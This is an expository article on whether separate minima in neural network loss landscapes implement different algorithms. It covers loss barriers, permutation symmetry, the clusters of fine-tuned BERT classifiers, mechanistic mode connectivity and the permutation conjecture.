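# Whether separate minima in neural network loss landscapes implement different algorithms

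## Minima, basins and what it means to run the same algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them using examples presented in random order. Two training runs on the same data therefore usually end at different weights, even when the two networks do the task equally well. Researchers disagree about whether such networks solve the task by different methods or carry out the same method with its parts arranged differently. Much of the evidence is geometric and comes from measuring how well a network performs when its weights lie somewhere between those of the two trained networks.

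### The loss landscape

A network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its input weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output weights scale the result on its way to the next layer.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data, for example the average squared difference between output and correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew slightly, then adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of examples, so the common method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

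With the data fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so one can picture it as a landscape where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height of the ground. Such a landscape can be drawn for two weights, but even ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in these experiments, has about 274,000. For simple models such as linear regression, the landscape is convex, like a bowl, and the loss along a straight line between two low points never rises above the higher of the two. Useful neural networks have nonconvex landscapes with many minima, often infinitely many, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that only some of these give good predictions on new data. "Minimum" here usually means a setting of the weights with very low loss that training has reached, which is seldom an exact minimum.

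The standard way to compare two minima is to walk the straight line between them. Let A and B be the full lists of weights of two networks with the same architecture. For any λ between 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − λ)A + λB is again a list of weights, so it defines a network that one can run on the data. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L of such a mixture exceeds the weighted average of the two networks' own losses. In the form that Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use:

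barrier(A, B) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of [ L((1 − λ)A + λB) − (1 − λ)L(A) − λL(B) ]

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier version with the error rate instead of the loss, and subtracts the plain average of the two networks' error rates. The choice of average makes no difference when both networks have the same error rate. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two networks and treated any rise in error under two percentage points as no barrier.

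*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak usually lies near the midpoint. The formula measures only that peak. It equals zero at both ends of the line, so it can never be negative, and it doesn't register a stretch of unusually low loss along the way, as *Git Re-Basin* (2022) points out. Accuracy, at least, does sometimes improve along the line. When Kiss and colleagues lined up the neurons of wide ResNet-20 networks and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner, test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average.

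Two networks are mode connected if some path between them, straight or curved, has a barrier of about zero ("mode" is another word for a minimum). They are linearly mode connected if the straight path does. In 2018, researchers found curved low-loss paths between image classifiers trained from different starting weights, but *REPAIR* (2022) observes that the straight-line barrier between independently trained networks is typically large.

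### A barrier between two copies

Two networks can work the same way despite a large loss barrier between them, even when each has only two neurons.

The task is to return the input x unchanged. Network A computes f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x). Its first neuron handles positive inputs and its second handles negative ones, so its input weights and output weights are both (1, −1). Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so both pairs of weights are (−1, 1). Both networks return x exactly. The table shows the loss along the straight line from A to B, measured as the average squared error on the inputs 1 and −1.

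| λ | Input weights | Output weights | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (network A) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.25x | 0.5625 |
| 1 (network B) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | x | 0 |

The mixture returns (1 − 2λ)²x. At λ = 1/2, the weights cancel, the network returns 0 for every input, and the squared error reaches 1. A barrier of 1 therefore separates the two networks, even though they perform the same computation.

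Real networks behave the same way. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that the line between a trained network and a copy of itself with the neurons reordered tends to cross a high loss barrier.

Neural networks have permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the neurons of a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's function. Crisostomi (2026) proves this in *Model Merging*. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so reordering a layer only reorders its outputs, and reordering the next layer's weights to match undoes the effect.

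A layer of n distinct neurons has n! orderings, and the counts for different layers multiply, so a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each has about 13 trillion equivalent versions of any one minimum. Two training runs have almost no chance of settling on the same ordering, so distance in weights is poor evidence of a difference in function. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives a similar warning based on the discovery of low-loss paths.

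### Three meanings of "basin"

Disagreements about basins are partly about what the word means. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, complained that people use it loosely for any area of fairly low loss, and proposed a stricter definition. They define a basin as a convex set, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The loss must be nearly constant across the set and rise just outside it. They chose straight lines because nearly all trained networks would fall into one region if any curved path counted. By this definition, A and B lie in different basins.

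A looser usage counts two networks as sharing a basin whenever any low-loss path joins them, even a curved one. Whether A and B qualify depends on how many neurons the network has. With exactly two, they do not. Any path from A to B must at some point bring one neuron's input weight to zero, which leaves at most one working neuron. One neuron can give the right answer for 1 or for −1 but not for both, so the loss must reach at least 0.5. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) built such paths in larger networks. It pulled two neurons together until their input weights coincided, readjusting all the other weights on the way, then swapped the two neurons' labels without changing the loss and retraced the path.

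Now give both networks a third neuron whose weights are all zero. The obstacle disappears:

1. Turn the spare neuron into a copy of A's first neuron. Its output weight is still zero, so the function stays the same.
2. Shift the output weight from the first neuron to the copy, keeping the sum constant. The first neuron is now idle.
3. Use the idle first neuron to replace the second in the same way, and then the idle second neuron to replace the copy.

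The result is network B with a spare neuron, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout. The straight line between the same two networks still peaks at 1. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved a general version for smooth activation functions. If a network has just enough neurons to reach zero loss and its solution is unique up to reordering, the reordered copies are isolated points, and one extra neuron per layer joins them all into a single zero-loss region. (Relu is not smooth, but in the small case above one can check each step by hand.)

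Even without a spare neuron, the straight-line and any-path meanings can differ sharply. A still returns x if we multiply its input weights by 100 and divide its output weights by 100. We can make this change gradually with zero loss throughout, but the network halfway along the straight line between the two versions returns about 25.5x, for a squared error of roughly 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for activation functions such as relu, such rescaling can make the straight-line barrier between two solutions in the same connected region arbitrarily large.

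A minimum's basin of attraction, a term from dynamical systems, is the set of starting points from which training leads to that minimum. Two minima can have separate basins even if only a low barrier lies between them. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) sketches such a case, with both minima in one shallow valley.

The idea fits gradient descent without randomness, where the starting weights determine the end point, better than it fits SGD. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from identical starting weights, changing only the order of the data and the random alterations to the images. For every network except the smallest, the error along the line between the two sets of trained weights rose to the level of random guessing. The end point of SGD therefore depends on the random choices made during training as well as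 on the starting weights. Below, "basin" has the straight-line meaning unless stated otherwise.

### Four standards of sameness

"The same algorithm" needs as careful a definition as "the same basin". Researchers use at least four standards, which differ in how much detail two networks must share.

In the weakest sense, two networks run the same algorithm if they give the same outputs on inputs from the training distribution. Equal benchmark accuracy is an even weaker condition, because two networks can have the same score and make different mistakes.

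A stricter standard is that the networks also behave the same way on altered inputs. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) give the example of photographs in which the background is correlated with the object. A classifier can learn to recognise the shape or the background, and only changing the background will show which one it uses. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same set of changes to the input leaves both unaffected.

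Two-neuron networks can also illustrate the difference between these standards. Suppose the training data contain only positive numbers, and network C has a single working neuron and computes relu(x). C agrees with A on every training input, but they behave differently outside the training distribution. For example, on the input −1, A returns −1 and C returns 0.

The straight line between A and C has no barrier on the training data, because they differ only in their second neuron, and A's second neuron contributes nothing when x is positive. So A and B compute the same function but have a barrier between them, while A and C compute different functions and have no barrier. These examples are hand-built and don't show how often SGD produces either situation.

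Two networks can also share an abstract algorithm, meaning that they follow the same procedure from input to output, even if different neurons carry it out. Networks can give the same output on every possible input without sharing an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, …, 10. Another looks for duplicates, and it always gives the same answer because ten entries drawn from ten possible numbers must include every number if none repeats.

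Sun and Toneva wrote six such procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. They then scored pairs of procedures by how hard it was to tell their networks apart from internal activity alone. Pairs of sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01. The number of algorithms depends partly on the chosen level of description, since sorting in ascending order and sorting in descending order can be counted as one method or two.

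The strictest standard is that two networks have the same circuit, the part of a network that carries out the algorithm. A circuit consists of particular neurons, attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the input) and the weights that connect them. The 100 transformers that Sun and Toneva built for each procedure had different architectures and weights, so they shared an algorithm without sharing a circuit. Positive inputs go through the first neuron in one of A and B and the second in the other, so their circuits differ if a neuron's position counts. Allowing neurons to be relabeled seems more sensible, and it makes the circuits identical.

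Neither the algorithm standard nor the circuit standard is guaranteed to give a unique answer, even for a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and a given circuit allowed several interpretations of what its neurons computed. Two candidate algorithms each passed a strict causal test, which requires that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activity in the network. If one network can fit two algorithms, describing two networks differently is not enough to show that they run different algorithms.

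### Three views

One view is that separate basins hold different strategies. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found clusters of text classifiers separated by loss barriers, and the clusters handled unfamiliar kinds of sentences differently. A second view is that separate minima are copies of one solution. *Git Re-Basin* argues that a landscape often has nearly a single basin once one allows for the reordering of neurons. A third view is that basins do not correspond to algorithms. The online essay *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues that training can be building a second algorithm while almost all of the visible fall in loss comes from the first.

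## The view that separate basins hold different strategies

This view rests mainly on two papers, one from 2022 about text classifiers and one from 2023 about image classifiers. Most earlier measurements of loss barriers came from image classification and suggested a single basin. Neyshabur and colleagues, for example, found no barrier between image classifiers that started from the same pretrained network. Jeevesh Juneja and four colleagues made the same kind of measurement on text classifiers in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* and found barriers.

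### A hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large body of text and released in 2018. To turn it into a classifier, researchers fine-tune it: they add a small output layer with random weights (the classification head) and continue training on labelled examples. Juneja and colleagues compared classifiers that started from the same copy of BERT and differed only in random seed.

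The experiments used three tasks. In MNLI, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". In QQP, the classifier decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In CoLA, it decides whether a sentence is acceptable English. "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" isn't.

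A classifier can do well on MNLI and QQP by answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Ordinary test data seldom expose this shortcut, so researchers have written diagnostic sets full of cases where shortcuts fail. The set for MNLI, HANS, targets three shortcuts.

| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept anything built from the same words | The doctor advised the president. | The president advised the doctor. |
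| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words | The judge behind the lawyer slept. | The lawyer slept. |
| Constituent: accept any complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The actor ran. |

For QQP, the diagnostic set is PAWS, which contains pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?" The HANS scores below count only pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a classifier that always uses the shortcut scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores 50%.

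The 100 MNLI classifiers came from McCoy and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that the classifiers scored almost the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst on the lexical overlap part of HANS, mixed the weights of each pair in steps of a tenth, and measured the loss of every mixture on 512 ordinary MNLI examples. The loss rose between a good scorer and a bad one, but there was little or no barrier between two good scorers or two bad ones. The barrier appeared in the ordinary MNLI loss, while the HANS loss had no matching peak along the same lines.

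### The convexity gap

To sort all 100 classifiers into basins, Juneja and colleagues needed a distance between any two of them. They found the ordinary loss barrier too coarse and replaced it with the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two networks:

gap(A, B) = max over 0 ≤ β, γ ≤ 1 of barrier( (1 − β)A + βB, (1 − γ)A + γB )

Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, with straight segments in between. The loss never rises above its value at the two ends, so the barrier is zero. But it rises by 0.2 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.2. The gap thus shows that each network is beside its own low point, with a ridge between the two low points.

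They then applied spectral clustering, which treats the classifiers as points joined by links that are stronger where the convexity gap is smaller. The method uses these links to compute a few coordinates for each classifier, placing strongly linked classifiers close together, and then divides the classifiers into groups. The coordinates can also give each classifier a score, equal to its distance from the centre of one group minus its distance from the centre of the other.

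On MNLI, that score had a correlation of 0.674 with accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS (ignoring the sign, which depends only on which group comes first). The correlation fell to 0.499 when the score used the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap. It was only 0.242 for the sharpness of each minimum, meaning how steeply the loss rises around it. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) also found sharpness a poor predictor for these BERT classifiers.

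### Two clusters

The 100 MNLI classifiers formed two clusters, one of 88 and one of 12. The 100 QQP classifiers also formed two clusters. Of the 48 CoLA classifiers, 47 formed one cluster and one fell outside it. The table gives the average scores. The QQP and CoLA scores are measures with a maximum of 1 rather than percentages.

| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
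| MNLI | Ordinary test data | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary test data | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Ordinary test data | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other linguistics papers | 0.537 | 0.576 |

MNLI is the clearest case. The 12 classifiers in the smaller cluster treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The other 88 take some account of sentence structure, but their score of 30.1% is still well below chance.

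Results on the constituent shortcut support the idea that the clusters differ in strategy, not only in quality. Classifiers that resisted this shortcut tended to belong to the word-overlap cluster. To make the constituent mistake, a classifier has to recognise that "the actor ran" is a complete clause, which a bag-of-words classifier cannot do. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and prone to syntactic shortcuts, and the smaller one as unaware of syntax. They considered whether the clusters differed in awareness of word position instead, but rejected this because cluster membership poorly predicted scores on the subsequence shortcut.

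The other two tasks, QQP and CoLA, provide less evidence. On PAWS, the two QQP clusters differ by only 0.012. The lone CoLA classifier did better than all the others on unfamiliar sentences, which fits the pattern, but it is only one network. Juneja and colleagues think it is probably a matter of chance whether a second CoLA cluster appears.

They also asked whether the classifiers in the smaller cluster just needed more training. For QQP, they saved each classifier after 15,000 and 25,000 steps and at the end of training, after 34,110. Some shortcut-using classifiers near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but classifiers near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it. If this holds generally, one could tell partway through training which strategy the finished network will use.

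### What else could explain the clusters

Much of this evidence could also be explained by the clusters separating better classifiers from worse ones. A classifier's position between the clusters had a correlation of 0.737 with ordinary MNLI accuracy, compared with 0.674 for HANS. The difference is larger on QQP, with correlations of 0.859 for ordinary test performance and 0.642 for PAWS. Juneja and colleagues respond that they computed the convexity gaps and the ordinary scores on the same data, which may inflate the agreement between the two. They also point out that all 12 word-overlap classifiers scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the other cluster's mean on HANS, against 1.0 on MNLI. Resistance to the constituent shortcut also went with slightly lower MNLI accuracy, which is hard to explain if the classifiers differ only in overall quality. This seems a fair answer for MNLI,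 but for QQP they concede that word overlap may not be what separates the clusters.

Distance between networks is another possible explanation. When Juneja and colleagues clustered the classifiers only by the distance between their weights, the correlation was 0.600 for HANS and 0.852 for PAWS. Barriers may cause networks to end up far apart, or networks that are far apart may be more likely to have a barrier between them. The researchers favour the first reading because the same distance corresponded to different gaps within a cluster than across clusters, but they do not rule out that distance matters most.

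The clusters also blend slightly at the boundary, where classifiers in the syntax cluster behave a little more like the word-overlap group. Behaviour also varies within a basin. Halfway between two word-overlap classifiers, the loss on HANS is markedly lower than at either end, although accuracy does not always improve. So the word-overlap basin contains networks that handle the trick sentences better than the ones training found there.

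Reordered neurons are a less likely explanation here than for networks trained from scratch, because all the classifiers started from the same copy of BERT. Juneja and colleagues ran the neuron-matching methods of *Git Re-Basin* on the attention heads and found that the neurons were already lined up, though the methods might have missed a better reordering.

The clusters seem to depend on the details of fine-tuning. When Juneja and colleagues trained the classification head alone before training the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank and the two-cluster pattern mostly disappeared. They had expected this, since training the head alone is a convex problem and should bring every run to about the same starting point. Model size matters too. The smallest version of BERT had barriers between all kinds of pairs of runs, while the largest had none, even between the runs that scored best and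 worst on HANS. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters.

### Looking inside the two groups

Barriers and test scores do not show where in the network the two kinds of classifier differ. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and the ten worst HANS scorers from the same 100 classifiers and stitched them together in pairs. In stitching, the early layers of one network feed directly into the later layers of another, and the accuracy of the hybrid shows how well the two halves work together.

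Hybrids made from two good scorers or two bad scorers lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, wherever the cut was. Hybrids of a good and a bad scorer also worked if the cut came early, but they lost significant accuracy once the first network supplied more than about three quarters of the layers. A statistical comparison of internal activity separated the two groups in the same late layers. Like the barrier, both differences appear on ordinary MNLI sentences. Brown and colleagues conclude that all these classifiers build similar general-purpose features and differ only in the layers near the end. They chose their 20 networks from the best and worst scorers, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be across the whole set.

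If the two groups share most of their processing, "two strategies" may overstate the difference. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for several strategies inside one fine-tuned BERT. They removed half of its components and repeated this with 12 random seeds. Each subnetwork came within three percentage points of the full network on MNLI. On HANS, their accuracy for sentences like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork handled these sentences but not those with swapped subjects and objects, and another did the reverse.

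Bhaskar and colleagues found the same nine attention heads in every subnetwork, including those that failed HANS completely. If heads were chosen at random, the expected overlap would be less than a thousandth of a head. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, as a word-overlap shortcut would require. All nine were in place before the network began to do well on HANS, and it improved through further heads that build on their output. Removing the shortcut heads from the full network lowered its HANS accuracy. These findings contradict the natural guess that a network contains rival subnetworks for word overlap and for syntax, and that training eventually picks one.

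This suggests a different reading of the two MNLI clusters, in which word-overlap classifiers may have only the core and syntax classifiers may have the core plus some additions. That would fit the finding that the two groups differ only in their late layers. The basins would then differ in degree as much as in kind. However, Bhaskar and colleagues studied the parts of single networks, not pairs of networks separated by a barrier.

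### Defining a mechanism by what a network ignores

Juneja and colleagues inferred strategies from differences that had arisen by chance. In 2023, Lubana and colleagues instead deliberately gave image classifiers different strategies, or "mechanisms", and then checked for barriers.

To make their standard of mechanistic similarity precise, they assume that a set of independent factors, such as shape and background, generates each image. An intervention changes one factor, leaves the rest alone and produces the image that would have resulted. A network is invariant to factor i if such changes do not, on average, raise its loss. Write I(θ) for the set of all factors to which the network with weights θ is invariant:

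I(θ) = { i : average loss of θ after changing factor i = loss of θ on the original data }

Two networks with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors, written I(θ₁) = I(θ₂). Testing one factor at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to each of two factors is also invariant to changing both at once.

The definition doesn't cover how a network computes its answer, so the sorting and duplicate-finding procedures of the previous section would count as mechanistically similar. The result also depends on which factors researchers test. Two networks that differ only in their response to lighting will look similar if researchers test only shape and background.

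### Planted cues and four tests

With ordinary photographs it is hard to change one factor and nothing else, so Lubana and colleagues planted a cue that gives away the answer. They worked with three sets of small pictures:

- CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as planes and cats. They added a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depends on the class.
- CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes. The colour of the box encodes the first digit of the class number and its position encodes the second.
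- Dominoes, which joins each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing. Each kind of clothing always goes with the same CIFAR-10 class.

Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works, and a box is much easier to detect than a cat. Networks trained with a reliable cue therefore came to depend on it, while those trained without it learned to recognise the object. Testing on four versions of the pictures distinguishes the two kinds of network.

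| Test pictures | Network that uses the cue | Network that uses the object |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | Correct | Correct |
| Cue removed | Accuracy drops | Correct |
| Cue randomised | Follows the misleading cue | Correct |
| Object randomised, cue kept | Still gives the class the cue indicates | About chance |

They compared cue networks with object networks along three kinds of path, using two common architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-13. The first was the straight line. The second was the straight line after neuron matching, which reordered the neurons of one network so that their activity resembled the other's as closely as possible. The third was a quadratic curve between the weights θ₁ and θ₂:

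θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

Here θ₁₂ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. Lubana and colleagues trained θ₁₂ so that points along the curve have low loss.

Both straight paths crossed a barrier, so reordering the neurons did not help. Quadratic paths without a barrier were easy to find, consistent with the same paper's proposition that some continuous low-loss path always exists in a large enough network. But when a curve had low loss on one version of the pictures, its loss did not stay low on the others. The network's dependence on the cue changes somewhere along the curve, and the loss on the data used to find the curve does not show this change. Juneja and colleagues saw something similar in text. They joined a word-overlap classifier to a syntax classifier by a bent path with nearly constant MNLI loss, but performance on HANS was poor along much of it.

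### The conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues conjectured from these results that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if their minima of the loss on a dataset cannot be linearly mode connected, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture.

The conjecture is independent of its converse, which says that different mechanisms imply a barrier, or equivalently that networks without a barrier share a mechanism. Readers often take the paper to support the converse. A pair of networks with different mechanisms and no barrier would refute the converse but not the conjecture, which could be refuted only by a pair with the same mechanism and an irremovable barrier. Lubana and colleagues state that they do not exclude pairs with different mechanisms and no barrier, and they give an example. If a model is just a matrix W with y = Wx, any mixture of two exact solutions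 is also an exact solution, whatever features the two rely on. The hand-built networks A and C from the previous section, which agree on positive inputs and differ on negative ones, are another example.

The paper's mathematical support is for the converse. It considers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that outputs the average of their activity. Along a straight line between two such networks, the input to each neuron changes at a constant rate. The graph of the neuron's output is therefore also a straight line, unless the neuron switches on or off, which bends the graph upwards. Every neuron counts with the same positive weight, so these bends cannot cancel. If two networks fit the data exactly and the output stays correct all the way between them, no neuron can switch on or off along the way, so the same neurons must be active in both networks on every training input.

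Lubana and colleagues then argue that features of different complexity require different patterns of active neurons. A feature's complexity is roughly the number of thresholds needed to determine the class from its value. The simplest feature needs only one, while a more complex feature needs several because the class alternates as the value increases. It follows that networks relying on features of different complexity have a barrier between them however their neurons are reordered. This theorem is a restricted form of the converse, since it shows that certain differences in mechanism imply a barrier.

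The evidence for the conjecture is experimental. In simulations of the same one-layer setting, with 512 neurons, networks that used the same feature could always be joined by a straight low-loss path, although for the more complex feature the neurons first had to be reordered. Lubana and colleagues also trained larger networks on pictures with cues, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on pictures without cues. At small and medium learning rates (step sizes in gradient descent), the network stayed linearly connected to its pre-fine-tuning state and kept using the cue. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two states, and the network stopped depending on the cue. When every picture in the first stage had carried a cue, even a small rate produced a barrier and changed the network's behaviour. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects,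 so fine-tuning had no mechanism to build on.

In all these cases, barriers and mechanisms changed together, which is consistent with both the conjecture and its converse. The conjecture would be hard to refute in practice. Finding the best reordering is computationally intractable for networks of realistic size, so Lubana and colleagues used a method that matches one layer at a time. If a barrier remains after this matching, a better reordering might still remove it. If two networks separated by a barrier pass every similarity test, a defender can still reply that some untested factor would distinguish them.

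Later accounts differ on whether the claim has been proven. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) states that Lubana and colleagues "prove" that networks without linear connectivity are mechanistically dissimilar, which overstates their result. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, still presents the claim as a conjecture.

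### Using a barrier to change a network's strategy

If a barrier implies a change of mechanism, then pushing a network across a barrier should make it drop a bad habit. Lubana and colleagues built a training method on this idea and called it connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from a network with weights θ_C that depends on a cue, and uses a small set of clean pictures without the cue. It minimises the sum of three terms:

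total = L(θ; clean pictures) + barrier term + (1/K) × invariance term

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean pictures. The barrier term is the average of

| 1 − L((1 − t)θ + tθ_C; pictures with the cue) |

over random values of t centred on 1/2. It is smallest when the loss between the new network and the old one is 1, so minimising it raises a ridge between them. The target of 1 is there because the loss has no upper limit and would otherwise grow without end. The invariance term compares pictures with and without the cue. For each of the K classes, it takes the average activity in the network's second-to-last layer for both kinds of picture and penalises the squared distance between the two averages.

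The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cues in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images. Earlier remedies for the same problem retrain only the last layer, or retrain the last layer and then the whole network.

| Fine-tuning method | Cue removed | Cue present | Cue randomised | Object randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
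| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

A high score in the last column is bad, because only the cue still indicates the class. After ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the network followed the cue 83.4% of the time, even though it scored well on clean pictures. With the new method it did so 8.75% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, but its accuracy on clean pictures was 1.6 percentage points lower. The method worked less completely on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was still 65.0% with the cue and 42.7% without it.

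To test how much of this is due to the barrier, Lubana and colleagues removed one term at a time. The scores below are with the object randomised, for networks trained with cues in 70% of the pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 78.6% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Without the barrier term | 18.6% | 88.9% | 29.2% |
| Without the invariance term | 8.26% | 25.5% | 10.6% |
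| Full method | 8.60% | 21.2% | 12.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the invariance term produces most of the reduction in dependence on the cue even without a barrier, so that dataset alone would be weak support for the geometric idea. CIFAR-100 is better evidence because the invariance term achieves almost nothing there by itself, while the barrier term reduces dependence on the cue from 89.8% to 25.5%.

A loss barrier does not determine which new strategy the network adopts. On Dominoes, the version without the invariance term scored 74.6% when the cue (a clothing picture) was absent and 28.2% when it was present. The network had learned to avoid the answer the cue indicated. This mechanism differs from the earlier one but still depends on the cue, which the invariance term is meant to prevent.

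### Planted strategies and natural ones

In the image experiments, the experimenters supplied both the cue and the difference between the networks. One network had seen the cue and the other had not, or one had further training on different data. Such pairs can show what the landscape looks like between two existing strategies, but not how often runs that differ only in seed end up with different strategies. The BERT classifiers do provide evidence on how often that happens, but their strategies are an interpretation of test scores, and the split is clean only on MNLI.

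Both groups offered reasons why ordinary image classifiers seemed to share one basin. Lubana and colleagues point to networks' preference for simple features. If every run on a dataset learns the same easiest feature, the networks are all mechanistically similar, and the simple paths that earlier researchers found between them may reflect that similarity. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers can work well enough using local textures and curves, whereas the meaning of a sentence depends on its whole structure, which leaves more room for different strategies. They add that early training on the image tasks is close to a convex problem, so different runs may settle into the same basin before they can diverge much.

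## The view that separate minima are copies of one solution

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, proposed that the order of the neurons accounts for nearly all loss barriers between independently trained networks. They conjectured that most networks SGD finds belong to one set, and that the neurons in each of these networks can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two networks in the set. The conjecture covers only minima that SGD reaches, in networks above some minimum width (the number of neurons per layer).

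### How many copies there are

A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1,166 orderings. *Git Re-Basin* puts the total at 10^3,498 for three such layers and 10^55,109 for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. So even if a network had only one underlying solution, reordering its neurons would produce a vast number of minima.

The large number of minima is not evidence that the solutions differ, but the count does not show that there is only one solution either, because a landscape with a thousand different solutions would contain this many copies of each.

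Rescaling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights also preserves the function. Entezari and colleagues set this aside because SGD tends to balance the two sets of weights and so reach a particular scaling, whereas it is equally likely to reach any ordering of the neurons.

### The first evidence

Trying every ordering is impossible for all but the tiniest networks, so Entezari and colleagues tested the conjecture indirectly. They compared networks from independent training runs with randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. The conjecture is true of the copies by construction, since undoing the reordering removes the barrier. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, barriers in the two groups were about the same size and changed with width and depth in the same way.

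*Git Re-Basin* points out that this test is weak, because the same result would appear if training found many different solutions, with barriers between them as well as between the copies of each. The comparison is even less informative for deep networks, because barriers in both collections are close to the maximum. The barrier between two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 was 0.90, about the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

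Entezari and colleagues also searched for good orderings by simulated annealing, which tries random changes. The search lowered barriers between shallow networks on two easy datasets of digit images but helped little with deeper networks.

"The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks" proves one result, for two networks with random, untrained weights and a single hidden layer of h neurons. With high probability, one network's hidden neurons can be reordered so that any weighted average of the two networks' weights produces nearly the same weighted average of their outputs. The bound on the error shrinks slowly, roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs the exponent is −1/24, so halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many neurons.

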